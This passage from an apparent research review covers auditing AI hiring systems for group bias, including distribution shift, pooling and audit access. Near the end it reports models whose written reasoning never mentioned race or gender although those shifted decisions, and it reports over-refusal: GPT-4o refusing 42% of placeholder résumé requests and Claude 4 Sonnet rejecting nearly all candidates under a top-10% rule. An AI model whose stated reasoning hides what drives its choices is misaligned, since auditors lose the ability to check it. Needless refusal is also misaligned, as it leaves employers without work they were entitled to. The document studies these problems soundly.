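Some fairness measures change less than others when the population changes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a case in which the share of qualified people in each group changes, but the distribution of model inputs stays the same among each group's qualified members and among its unqualified members. If the high band in the worked example consists of exactly the qualified applicants, then 0.8 is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of qualified people whom the system recommends, and 0.2 is the false positive rate (FPR).

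Under this condition, Asiaee and Aryan prove that each group's error rates stay the same. If the provider's test found equal error rates for both groups, they will also be equal in use. Equal selection rates generally do not carry over. They survive only if the system is no better than chance at picking out qualified people, or if the two groups' shares of qualified people change in exactly the right proportion:

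change for A / change for B = (TPR − FPR for B) / (TPR − FPR for A)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the two shares must rise or fall by the same amount. If both went from 50% to 70%, both selection rates would be 0.62 and the ratio would still be 1.

A third measure, predictive parity, can also fail. It requires that a recommendation be equally likely to be correct for each group. In the provider's test, 80% of the recommended applicants in each group were qualified. At the second employer, the figure is 0.48/0.56, or 86%, for group A and 0.16/0.32, or 50%, for group B. A recruiter there might start to discount recommendations for members of B, although the system has the same error rates for both groups.

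An auditor can sometimes infer from a provider's test report that error rates will be equal across groups in use, but the inference depends on a condition that may not hold. Suppose many qualified members of group B apply to one employer through a short form on their phones. The model then has less information about them and may recommend fewer of them, and the error rates in the report no longer apply. Asiaee and Aryan consider their condition most plausible when the frequency of an outcome changes but its link to people's features does not. To check the condition directly, an auditor would need to know which of the employer's applicants were qualified, including those it rejected.

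If the condition holds, an auditor can estimate error rates and accuracy at a new employer without knowing which of its applicants were qualified. The auditor needs the provider's labelled test data and each applicant's features and group.

### Bounds on how far the gap can grow

An auditor who doesn't know the employer's population exactly may still know roughly how far it could differ from the test. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove upper limits on the gap between two groups' selection rates for such cases. For the kind of change that Asiaee and Aryan study, the limit is

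gap in use ≤ gap in test + B₁ · |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ · |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

where B is the most that a group's share of qualified people can have changed. At the second employer, group A's share went from 50% to 60% and group B's from 50% to 20%:

0 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24

The true gap is 0.56 − 0.32 = 0.24, which equals the limit because the two shares moved in opposite directions. If group A's share had fallen to 40% instead, the limit would still be 0.24, but the true gap would be 0.12.

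Chen and colleagues prove another limit for covariate shift, in which people's features change in frequency but keep the same relation to being qualified. It depends on how much more or less common each kind of applicant has become. In group A, high-band applicants are 1.2 times as common as in the test and low-band applicants 0.8 times, which gives a variance of 0.04. In group B the factors are 0.4 and 1.6, and the variance is 0.36. The limit is then

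0 + √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04) + √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.36) = 0.40

which is correct but much higher than the true gap.

To use the first theorem, an auditor needs the true and false positive rates and a value of B for each group. A good test report contains the rates, but it cannot contain B for an employer that has not yet bought the system. An auditor who knows nothing about the employer has to set both values of B to 0.5, since a share of 50% could fall to zero or rise to 100%. The resulting limit is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is already the largest gap this system could produce anywhere, so the theorem adds no information. It becomes useful when the auditor knows even roughly what the employer's shares are. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.10, the auditor has to show that the two shares differ from those in the test by no more than 17 percentage points in total. An employer might be able to show this from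 its application forms.

The theorems limit the difference between two rates, but the four-fifths rule concerns their ratio. A gap of 0.10 means a ratio of 0.83 if the higher rate is 0.60, but only 0.50 if the higher rate is 0.20. The auditor must also know which kind of change took place, because Chen and colleagues warn against simply combining the two limits when both kinds occur. A more accurate system is more sensitive to its population. If the provider improved the system so that it recommended 90% of the high band and 10% of the low band, the gap at the second employer would grow from 0.24 to 0.32.

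Later work tries to avoid specifying the change so exactly. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) calculates the worst gap over every population within a chosen distance of the tested one. The distance measures how much people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other. If that gap is small, the auditor can certify the system for all these populations.

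But Ehyaei and colleagues hold each person's group and true label fixed, so every population they consider has the same share of qualified people in each group as the test did. If being in the high band means being qualified, the certificate does not cover the second employer. It does cover a change in the model's inputs for the qualified members of a group, as with the short phone form. The auditor also has to choose the distance. The method includes guidance on how large it should be to allow for a small test sample, but not on how far one employer's applicants are from the people in the test.

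An auditor still needs facts about the deployment, but these results reduce the facts needed to a few numbers. Chen and colleagues argue that fairness guarantees should come with limits of this kind, just as measurements come with margins of error. For each group, a provider could easily add the difference between the true and false positive rates to a model card, since it can calculate this without knowing who the customers will be.

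### How pooling hides a gap

A provider may combine data from several jobs or employers before calculating the impact ratio. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.86 (White) |
| Finance | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 (Black) |
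| Both jobs pooled | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,200 of 2,000 | 0.92 (Black) |

The pooled ratio passes the four-fifths rule comfortably because Black applicants' lead of 100 recommendations in the warehouse offsets half of their shortfall of 200 in finance, but that lead does not help a Black applicant for the finance job. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) compare this to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, and they found that pooling hid real disparities in the records of the hiring vendor pymetrics. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found nearly equal overall figures but a ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs.

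Even if the auditor knows that the White rate was 0.60 in both jobs and that equal numbers applied for each, a pooled ratio of 0.92 could conceal a finance ratio as low as 0.17. The Black rates must average 0.55, but they could be 1.00 in the warehouse and 0.10 in finance.

Pooling can also make a system look worse than it is. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes how the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied in 1973. Women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments compared, but they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. This kind of reversal between separate and pooled results is called Simpson's paradox. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that it cannot happen if both groups are spread across the departments in the same proportions. The warehouse and finance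 example meets this condition, since half of each group applied for each job, but pooling still hid the gap. An auditor who confirms that the groups applied for the same mix of jobs has therefore ruled out a reversal, but gaps in different jobs could still cancel out. The auditor needs the figures for each job, because the error from pooling can go in either direction and no standard correction will fix it.

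### How many people a test needs

Separate figures for each job come from fewer people, so chance affects them more. Suppose the true selection rates are 0.60 for one group and 0.48 for another, a ratio of exactly 0.8. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

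n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, 0.54. The result is

n = (1.381 + 0.589)² / 0.0144 ≈ 270

If the smaller group makes up 4% of applicants, finding 270 of its members takes about 6,750 applicants. This assumes the auditor compares two groups of equal size. An auditor who compares the smaller group with all other applicants needs only about 140 of its members, or about 3,500 applicants, because the rate for such a large comparison group has almost no sampling error.

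Many jobs attract too few applicants for a test to reliably detect a gap between groups. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues report an average of 2,404 applications per position, and 3.57% of applicants gave their race as Black. An average position would therefore have about 86 Black applicants, and with so few, a test would miss a ratio of 0.8 roughly 40% of the time.

Very small groups present a harder problem. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many members of a group a system must reject before the result is statistically significant. If the system rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least 9 members of a group of 10. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, even rejecting every member of a group is not significant unless the group has at least 35 members.

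A provider's test report may pool data across groups, which can hide a gap, or separate the groups but have too little data to show one. An auditor who reads "no significant difference found" should therefore first check how many people were in each group. If the report omits those numbers, the finding is nearly worthless as evidence of fairness.

### Reading the records or querying the system

Researchers disagree about what access an auditor should have, and the selection-rate formula helps to show what the disagreement is about. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need black-box access at a minimum. Their argument runs as follows:

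1. Developers can produce many different models from the same training data, and the same is true of a training procedure or a model architecture. These models may differ in accuracy and fairness.
2. Only access to the trained model reveals how that particular model behaves.
3. Querying is the least intrusive form of such access. It exposes few trade secrets, works in the same way for every kind of model, and lets auditors try cases that have not yet come up.

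The first premise is sound for the records it covers, because two engineers with the same data can produce models that treat women differently. But a provider's file usually also contains test results, which do concern the trained model. Their weakness is that the provider chose the tests and reported the results. Auditors would avoid that weakness by running their own queries. This is a good reason for black-box access, but it is a different reason from the ambiguity in the first premise.

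The second premise holds if the auditor queries the version that the employer runs, with the same threshold and prompt. Cen and Alur state that black-box results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but they also list as an open concern whether audit evidence reflects the deployed system. For example, a provider could supply a test account with default settings that no customer uses.

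Even perfect black-box access gives an auditor only f. An auditor who sends the example system a million invented applicants will learn that it recommends 80% of the high band and 20% of the low band, but not that the second employer's ratio is 0.57. Cen and Alur write that the key thing an auditor of disparate impact needs is the distribution of people on whom to test the system, and that it is not clear that anything beyond black-box access is necessary once the auditor has it. In terms of the formula, they want the auditor to have both f and P.

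Casper and colleagues point out that an AI system accepts so many inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction, and the results depend on which ones they choose. Documents help them choose better inputs. If an unrepresentative group of people labelled the training data, the auditor can test for the biases that group is likely to have. Reports of the developer's own tests let the auditor concentrate on what those tests left out.

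The number of possible inputs matters a lot for finding rare failures, such as one odd phrase that makes a system reject a good candidate, but much less for estimating selection rates. A rate is an average, so a random sample of 270 applicants from each group estimates it equally well whether there are a thousand possible applications or a trillion. This fits Goyal, Cen and Ho's finding that extra queries helped more than deeper access when estimating a gap between groups.

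The claim that documents help auditors aim their tests is more relevant to bias in use, but whether it holds depends on what the documents contain. A card with results by band would lead an auditor to ask the second employer how many members of each group fall into the high band, while a card with only the two overall rates would not. A provider's file also cannot direct an auditor to something the provider never considered, such as an employer's new application form.

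The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. They differ more over how far to tailor an audit to each system. Cen and Alur favour standard procedures that work for many systems and think full access is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever an audit calls for closer scrutiny. An audit for deployment-context bias must be tailored, mostly to the employer's applicants and settings, and full access to the model's weights would not reveal who applied.

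Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor presumes either that a system complies with a fairness requirement or that it does not, and gives up that presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. In the worked example, an auditor with only the provider's records has too little evidence to overturn either presumption for either employer. Both employers would pass if the auditor presumed compliance and fail if the auditor presumed noncompliance, although one has a ratio of 1 and the other 0.57. The presumption also affects what evidence auditors receive, because a provider presumed compliant gains nothing by handing over data from use, while a provider who must prove compliance has a reason to collect them.

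## Surveys of what the documents say about bias and setting

A provider's records are much more useful to an auditor if they give test results for each group and describe the people in the test. Surveys find that few published documents include this information. Because the surveys cover public documents, they may understate what a provider would show an auditor under a contract or a law. But a deployer that downloads a free model may have only the public documents.

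### A count of 32,111 model cards

The largest count is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which covers 74,970 models that were on the model-sharing website Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that indicate a section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

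| Section | All cards with the section | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The limitations and evaluation sections, where a reader would look first for bias, were each missing from more than four in five cards. The shares of cards with these sections were also falling, while the share with a training section was rising.

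Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences in each section by theme. Of the filled-in evaluation sections, 37.8% described the test data and 26.9% gave results. Combined with the table, this means about 4% of all cards (0.154 × 0.269) had an evaluation section with results. The true figure may be higher, because sorting sentences could miss results in tables. Results for separate groups can only be rarer, and Liang and colleagues observe that developers tended to report one figure for a whole test set. They contrast this with medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical trial results by sex, race and age.

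The limitations sections did mention bias, but often in terms too vague to be much use to an auditor. One developer warned that a model might have the same biases as BERT, the older language model it was built on. That is probably true of every model built on BERT, and the developer did not specify a group, task or size of effect. Disclaimers, such as a note that a model was not meant for production, appeared in 11.6% of all filled-in limitations sections but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. So part of the extra text on popular cards is warnings about relying on the model.

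Keyword searches count a section as filled in even if it contains only one vague sentence, and they may miss a careful discussion of bias under an unusual heading. The cards are also four years old, and many belonged to small projects that nobody would use to make decisions about people.

### Closer readings of fewer cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered evaluation metrics. That share is about six times the one found in 2022, but documentation did not necessarily improve that much, because the two studies chose and coded their cards differently. Even in 2022, the cards of popular models were three times as likely as the average card to have an evaluation section. Only about 60% of the 100 cards covered out-of-scope uses, the category closest to the setting of use. A deployer reading the rest would find no warning about where not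 to use the model.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, read far fewer cards but compared them with what experts think a card should contain. They compiled a list of 43 ethical requirements from 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies of model cards, and the cards themselves. They then checked ten cards against the list. Five came from 22 cards that the earlier studies had praised, and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

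The number of requirements covered fell at each step from theory to practice. The European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI covered 34 of the 43, and Mitchell and colleagues' original model card template covered 20. The five praised cards covered 13 between them, and the five trending cards covered 11.

All ten cards described the quality of the data, the training or the results. None met any of the four fairness requirements, under which developers must explain how they involved people with a stake in the model and how they looked for bias in the data, during training and in the output. Some cards acknowledged that the model might be biased but did not explain how anyone had checked. Mitchell and colleagues' template already covers three of these four requirements, so the cards left out information that the template calls for.

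The cards covered the setting of use just as poorly. None explained the factors that influence the model's accuracy, although "factors" is one of the template's nine headings. None explained how developers would keep checking accuracy after release or how a person could override the model's predictions, and the template covers neither topic.

Ten cards are too few to estimate a rate. If they had been a random sample, finding none that met a requirement would still be consistent with up to 26% of all cards meeting it, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. But half of these cards were chosen because other researchers had recommended them, which makes the result more worrying than the same result from a random sample.

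### What leading developers disclose about use

Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Since 2023, a group of mostly US academics has scored the developers of these models on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored each of the 1,300 items independently and agreed on 89.4% of them before discussing the rest. Companies could then contest their scores.

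The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall exaggerates the change in company behaviour, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. Differences between topics within the 2025 edition are more informative:

| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Measures against harm for customers to apply | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
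| Risks | 32% |
| Impact (who uses the model, and in which products) | 29% |
| Usage data (how much people use it, where and for what) | 25% |

All 13 developers listed permitted and prohibited uses of their models, but they published far less about how customers actually use them. None gave detailed statistics on the amount of use. Anthropic disclosed more than most about the kinds of use, having published an analysis of a million consumer conversations.

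Usage statistics would help an auditor even if they did not mention bias. If a provider disclosed that a third of its use came from Brazil, an auditor could check whether the bias tests included any Portuguese. But a company could get a perfect score on the index without reporting how different groups fare when its model is used, because none of the 36 indicators on downstream matters covers this. The indicators on risk come closer, since bias is one of the risks a developer may test for. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, while 12 published tests of what their models could do.

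Information about use is also hard to find. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for public information on the six companies that had not written reports. The agent found material the human team had missed on 3 to 14 downstream indicators per company, but almost none on training data and other inputs. Their explanation is that information on inputs tends to be in a few long documents, such as model cards, which people read well. An auditor who reads only the model card could therefore miss much of what a company has published about use.

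The newest system cards contain many tests, but bias is a small part of what they cover. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts tests for dangerous biological knowledge, automated AI research and cyberattacks first. It lists "bias and integrity" further down, as one area in a standard set of safety evaluations, and describes the results of the whole set as mixed compared with the previous model. That is too general for an employer who wants to use the model to rank job applications. The employer would need separate bias results, with the task, language and groups in each test.

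The test results in the same card may not describe the product an employer uses. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to the summary, Anthropic ran the standard safety evaluations on Mythos, which only vetted customers can use directly, while everyone else gets Fable. Fable's extra safeguards concern biology and cybersecurity, so they probably make little difference to bias in hiring. An employer's own filters and prompt could make a larger difference, and Anthropic could not have tested those before release.

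### How documents are supposed to help, and why they often don't

Low counts would matter less if a few good documents were enough to change how people use AI. From the frameworks they reviewed, Winecoff and Bogen identify four ways in which documentation might help:

- It can inform the people who use a system later about its purpose, limits and risks.
- It can help groups that seldom work together, such as engineers and lawyers, to discuss those risks.
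- Writing or reading it can prompt developers to think about ethical problems.
- It can reinforce good practice in development and governance generally.

The first is the most relevant to bias in use because it can reveal a mismatch between the training data and the setting where a deployer plans to use the system.

Winecoff and Bogen treat all four as hypotheses. Only 8 of the 37 frameworks came with empirical evidence about how they worked in practice, and direct evidence that documents improve governance is limited. One experiment gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset, and gave some of them documentation of the data. Those with the documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting, but the others often recognised the problems once the researcher pressed them. Both groups had difficulty working out what to do about the problems. This is weak evidence from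 a small study, but it suggests that documents are mainly useful for helping people notice problems earlier.

The studies of practitioners also help explain why so many cards are thin. Companies seldom reward documentation in evaluations and promotions, so developers spend little time on it. Some leave questions blank, and others reuse text from another system's documents. Some misunderstand how bias can arise in their work and wrongly write that it isn't a concern. An auditor who reads that bias is "not applicable" should ask what test supports this, and could compare the wording with the provider's other files to see whether someone copied it.

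Other developers recognise a problem and still don't record it. Some feel unqualified to speculate about the many ways people might use a system. Some worry that a list of ethical concerns would give users a false sense of security, and others may want to avoid personal responsibility. Winecoff and Bogen add that a written admission could create legal or public relations risks if outsiders saw it. If so, developers could be less candid in documents that will be made public.

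Business decisions also affect which groups appear in a document. In one organisation that an ethnographer studied, staff who labelled data understood that identities such as race are complex, but the organisation recorded race as a set of mutually exclusive categories. An auditor can compare results only for the categories in the file. A record of tests for US racial categories, for example, is of little help to an employer in India worried about caste.

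General-purpose models make deployment-context bias harder to detect from documentation. A team adapting a model built by another team in the same company can ask that team what a sentence in the model card means. Winecoff and Bogen point out that this is difficult or impossible when the model comes from another company. The original developers may also not have foreseen how the model would be used, in which case the document lacks the details that would reveal the risks of that use.

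### Which gaps a better template can close

When a document contains nothing useful about bias, its author may have left a field empty, filled it with a general statement, or been unable to know the relevant facts.

Empty fields are the easiest to fix, especially if software can fill them. Only 639 of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues examined had a section on environmental impact, but 542 of these (85%) came from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. A similar tool could print selection rates for each group whenever a developer runs a test, but only if the test data included each person's group, which many datasets do not record. Adding a heading to a template for developers to fill in is less promising, because the original template already had questions about fairness and none of the ten cards in *Model Cards Revisited* answered them.

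A detailed model card can still lack the information an auditor needs about bias. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had short cards or none. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged 597 words. Over the next three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models whose cards had not changed. The increase gives developers a reason to write cards. But in 40 minutes, a writer can collect what is already known about a model and probably can't run a new bias test for each group.

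General statements call for stricter questions. The researchers behind the transparency index faced this problem with their own indicators. Earlier editions gave companies a point for any clear description of several capabilities, which rewarded phrases as uninformative as "text generation". The 2025 edition gives the point only for a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained the model to have. A template could do the same for bias by replacing an open question about ethical concerns with a table:

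| Field | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Task and language | Ranking applications for sales jobs, in English |
| Source of the test population | Applicants to two US retailers, 2025 |
| People in each group | 410 men, 390 women |
| Selection rate for each group | 0.50 and 0.46 |
| Threshold or prompt | Score above 0.5 |

A provider could not fill in this table with a remark about BERT. If it had no such figures, it would have to leave the fields empty, and an auditor would learn more from the empty fields than from the remark. An employer in Germany that hires nurses could also see at once that its case had not been tested. A template cannot settle whether good figures on such a test predict fair results in use.

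Whatever template they use, developers cannot document facts they do not have, such as how women will fare at an employer that has not yet bought the system. Even after release, developers may lack such facts if they do not deal directly with users. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, lack key information from deployers about how much and for what purposes people use their models. Both companies scored well on usage data, partly because developers earn a point on the index if they say they lack a piece of information and name the organisation that has it.

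Templates could include that rule. An entry such as "selection rates among your own applicants: unknown to us, available from your recruitment records" would show an auditor where to look next. It would also stop readers from taking an omission to mean there was nothing to report.

Providers could also use the rule as an excuse. A provider that runs a system on its own servers may have logs from every customer but never have compared the groups. A company also generally gets the point on the index when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as it is clear about the contract, but providers usually have some say in what their contracts allow. So an auditor who reads "unknown" should ask whether the provider could have found out, for example by requiring customers to send back selection rates as a condition of sale.

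### Documents that change during use

A provider could also add the missing facts later. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), Mehta and colleagues argue that the way AI systems are designed requires documents that change along with them. They think the limits of past and current documentation methods show how such documents should be built if even a system's designers, let alone the people it affects, are to understand its behaviour. They regard this as an open problem.

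*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a related argument about systems that learn from feedback. A datasheet describes a fixed dataset, but a system in use generates new data and eventually changes the data it learns from. Suppose an employer retrains its screening system each year on the people it hired the year before. If the first version advances too few women, the next one learns from a group with too few women, and the gap may grow even though the original datasheet still accurately describes the original data.

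Documents soon go out of date, even when a model is not retrained while in use. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released the next version of the model ten weeks later, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An employer whose software vendor switched to the new model would be using a system that the September card did not describe. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a change log, but six, including Amazon and Meta, do not disclose how they number and retire versions. Wan and colleagues warn that customers of such companies may find it hard to make sure they are using the right version.

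A change log covers what the provider did to the model, not whether an employer raised its threshold or began to attract different applicants. To record these events, the provider would need regular reports from each deployer, or the deployer would have to keep its own document. Either document could be as uninformative as the current cards unless it included selection rates for each group, with dates and the number of people. An auditor who received those figures would be working with outcome data and would have to check how the deployer collected them.

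## Experiments on whether reported bias tests predict bias in use

A provider's bias tests are usually the only measurements of bias in the file an auditor reads, so the auditor has to judge how well they predict bias at a particular employer or hospital. Researchers have studied this by measuring bias in the same model twice, first with a standard test and then under conditions closer to real use.

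Bias test results and results in use can agree in several ways. The model that looks least biased in the test may also be the least biased in use, which is all a buyer choosing between models needs to know. A model may also favour the same group in both settings. But an auditor who wants to accept a provider's impact ratio of 0.92 as evidence about a particular employer needs the gap between groups to be about the same size in both settings.

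### Choosing the least biased model

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether standard tests identify the least biased model. They tested seven language models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM) for gender stereotypes about 40 occupations, half of which employ mostly men and half mostly women.

One of the standard tests uses WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The researchers asked each model whom "he" refers to and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer, the physician. They then replaced "he" with "she". A model that gives the correct answer a higher probability with "he" than with "she" is relying on a stereotype about physicians.

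One of the realistic tasks was to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation. Each Llama model wrote 30 stories per occupation and each PaLM model wrote 64, and the researchers counted pronouns to determine whether the child was a boy or a girl. The other two tasks were to write profiles of a product's imaginary users and to write practice paragraphs for English learners.

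Lum and colleagues scored the results in three ways:

stereotype = average of (share that fits the stereotype − share that goes against it)

neutrality = average of |male share − female share|

skew = average of (male share − female share)

In the writing tasks, each score is an average over the occupations. Suppose a model makes 10% of its nurses and 90% of its mechanics male. Its skew is 0 because the two occupations cancel out, but its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8. A card that reported only the skew would make this model look unbiased.

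The standard tests gave one score for each of the three metrics. The stereotype score came from WinoBias, and the other two came from a test of whether a male or a female word is more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". Among the three Llama models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three metrics. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three tasks, each scored in three ways). A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The patterns for PaLM were similar.

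Nine comparisons of the same three models are too few to prove that standard tests are worthless. If the comparisons were independent, even a test that picked the right model half the time would do this badly in about 9% of such experiments. Still, a buyer who relied on the tests here would have gained nothing. The tests' data may be part of the reason. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of the datasets behind such tests, found that many widely used ones have gaps and imbalances that limit how far their results generalise.

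Results from the different writing tasks also agreed little with one another, although the tasks shared the same metrics and occupations. This is a harder problem for auditors, because replacing the standard test with a single realistic one would not solve it. A good result for bedtime stories did not predict a good result for language exercises, and it would probably be even less useful for predicting bias in ranking job applicants. Lum and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own test. They acknowledge that they did not base their prompts on a systematic review of how people phrase such requests.

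### Internal measures and changes of format

Earlier researchers compared bias inside a model with bias in how it performs tasks. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and a common internal measure is whether the numbers for an occupation are closer to those for "he" or "she". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) compared one such measure with bias in two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech, and found no reliable correlation. Lum and colleagues reviewed this and later studies and report that researchers have mostly found internal measures of little use for predicting bias in tasks.

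Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Bias after Prompting* that earlier studies had found low correlations because they measured bias inside the model and bias in the task with different metrics, which might have captured different things. They instead used a single metric, the difference in how often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun and when it contains a female one. Four models completed the WinoBias sentences as plain text, then answered the same sentences as multiple-choice questions. Across the 40 occupations, the two sets of differences had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

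A high correlation means that the pattern across occupations stayed similar, but the size of the bias can still change. If every difference halved, the correlation would still be perfect. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22 to 10 percentage points when the researchers switched from plain text to questions.

Artificial text can also be a good substitute for real text. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, put different names into otherwise identical sentences and measured how much each name shifted a model's judgement, such as whether a sentence about a politician was positive. They used both AI-written sentences and real ones from news articles, tweets and other sources. For Llama 3 70B, the shifts in the two kinds of sentences had correlations between 0.88 and 0.98. The names belonged to politicians, parties,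 companies and news outlets, so the result may not hold for groups such as women or older people.

In both of these experiments the model did the same task before and after the change, whereas Lum and colleagues changed the task. A provider's test may therefore be a reasonable guide to which groups a model favours if the employer uses the model for the tested task. Experiments on hiring show that even then the size of the gap between groups can change a great deal.

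### Adding an employer's details to a hiring prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from a hiring test that models had passed. A model read real résumés of IT workers and decided whom to interview. The researchers changed only the names, to make the same candidate appear Black or White, male or female. The prompt also told the model not to discriminate. Averaged over four versions of this instruction, the gaps in interview rates in this simple test were close to zero.

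They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The résumés and the instructions against discrimination stayed the same. These additions produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. A 12-point gap fails the four-fifths rule unless the system interviews at least 60% of the favoured group.

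In three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, the race gap came and went as the prompt changed:

| Prompt | Form of answer | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Near zero |
| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| With details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With details about Meta and the top 10% rule | Reasoning, then yes or no | Gap returns |

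The researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the last row because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when given the top 10% rule. A provider that had run only the first test could truthfully report almost no bias, and an auditor could not predict the results in the other three rows from that report.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the gap. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning and examined 63 résumés for which its decision changed when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The reasoning never mentioned either, although interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points. An auditor who sampled logged explanations from such a system could find all of them acceptable.

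The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture. Those phrases, which mention people from all backgrounds, might otherwise have explained why the models favoured Black and female candidates. When résumés were anonymous, models still favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college over those from a mostly White one. A college can signal things other than race, such as prestige, so this result is harder to interpret.

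The experiment is a limited model of hiring because most prompts lacked a detailed job description and the company details came from only a few firms, including Meta, General Motors and Palantir. The gaps are evidence of how models react to such details, but not of how these firms hire.

### Biases that keep their direction

The gaps in these prompts changed size but kept the same direction. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found a preference for women in a very different setting. They had an AI model convert 60 US résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, into the standard Japanese format. They gave each résumé 12 male and 12 female names and asked five models, in Japanese, to score the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at fictional companies. A female name raised the overall score by an average of 0.162 points.

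The bias toward women was similar in finance and healthcare, and in jobs as different as doctor and secretary. The abstract describes the bias as significant in all five models, but in Llama 3.3 70B it was too small to distinguish from chance in the main condition. In earlier tests with English-language résumés, most models had also favored women. An auditor who knew only those tests would have correctly predicted the direction of the bias in Japan for at least four of the five models, even though Japanese companies have few female managers.

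The size of the effect is harder to translate into hiring decisions. The scores are whole numbers, so an average difference of 0.16 would result if about one application in six gained a point when the name changed from male to female. Selection rates would differ by 16 percentage points if all of those applications were just below an employer's cut-off, and would be equal if none were.

Telling the models to ignore gender lowered the effect only to 0.137, a change that could easily be due to chance. Karvonen and Marks's simple test included an instruction not to discriminate, which may have hidden a stable preference without removing it, and this may explain part of their result. The two experiments used mostly different models, so this is a conjecture, but an auditor could check it by asking the provider for results without the instruction.

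Replacing names with a placeholder removed nearly all of the effect in four of the models, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. An employer would probably not have learned of this problem from separate documents on the name filter and the model, because it arose only when the two were used together.

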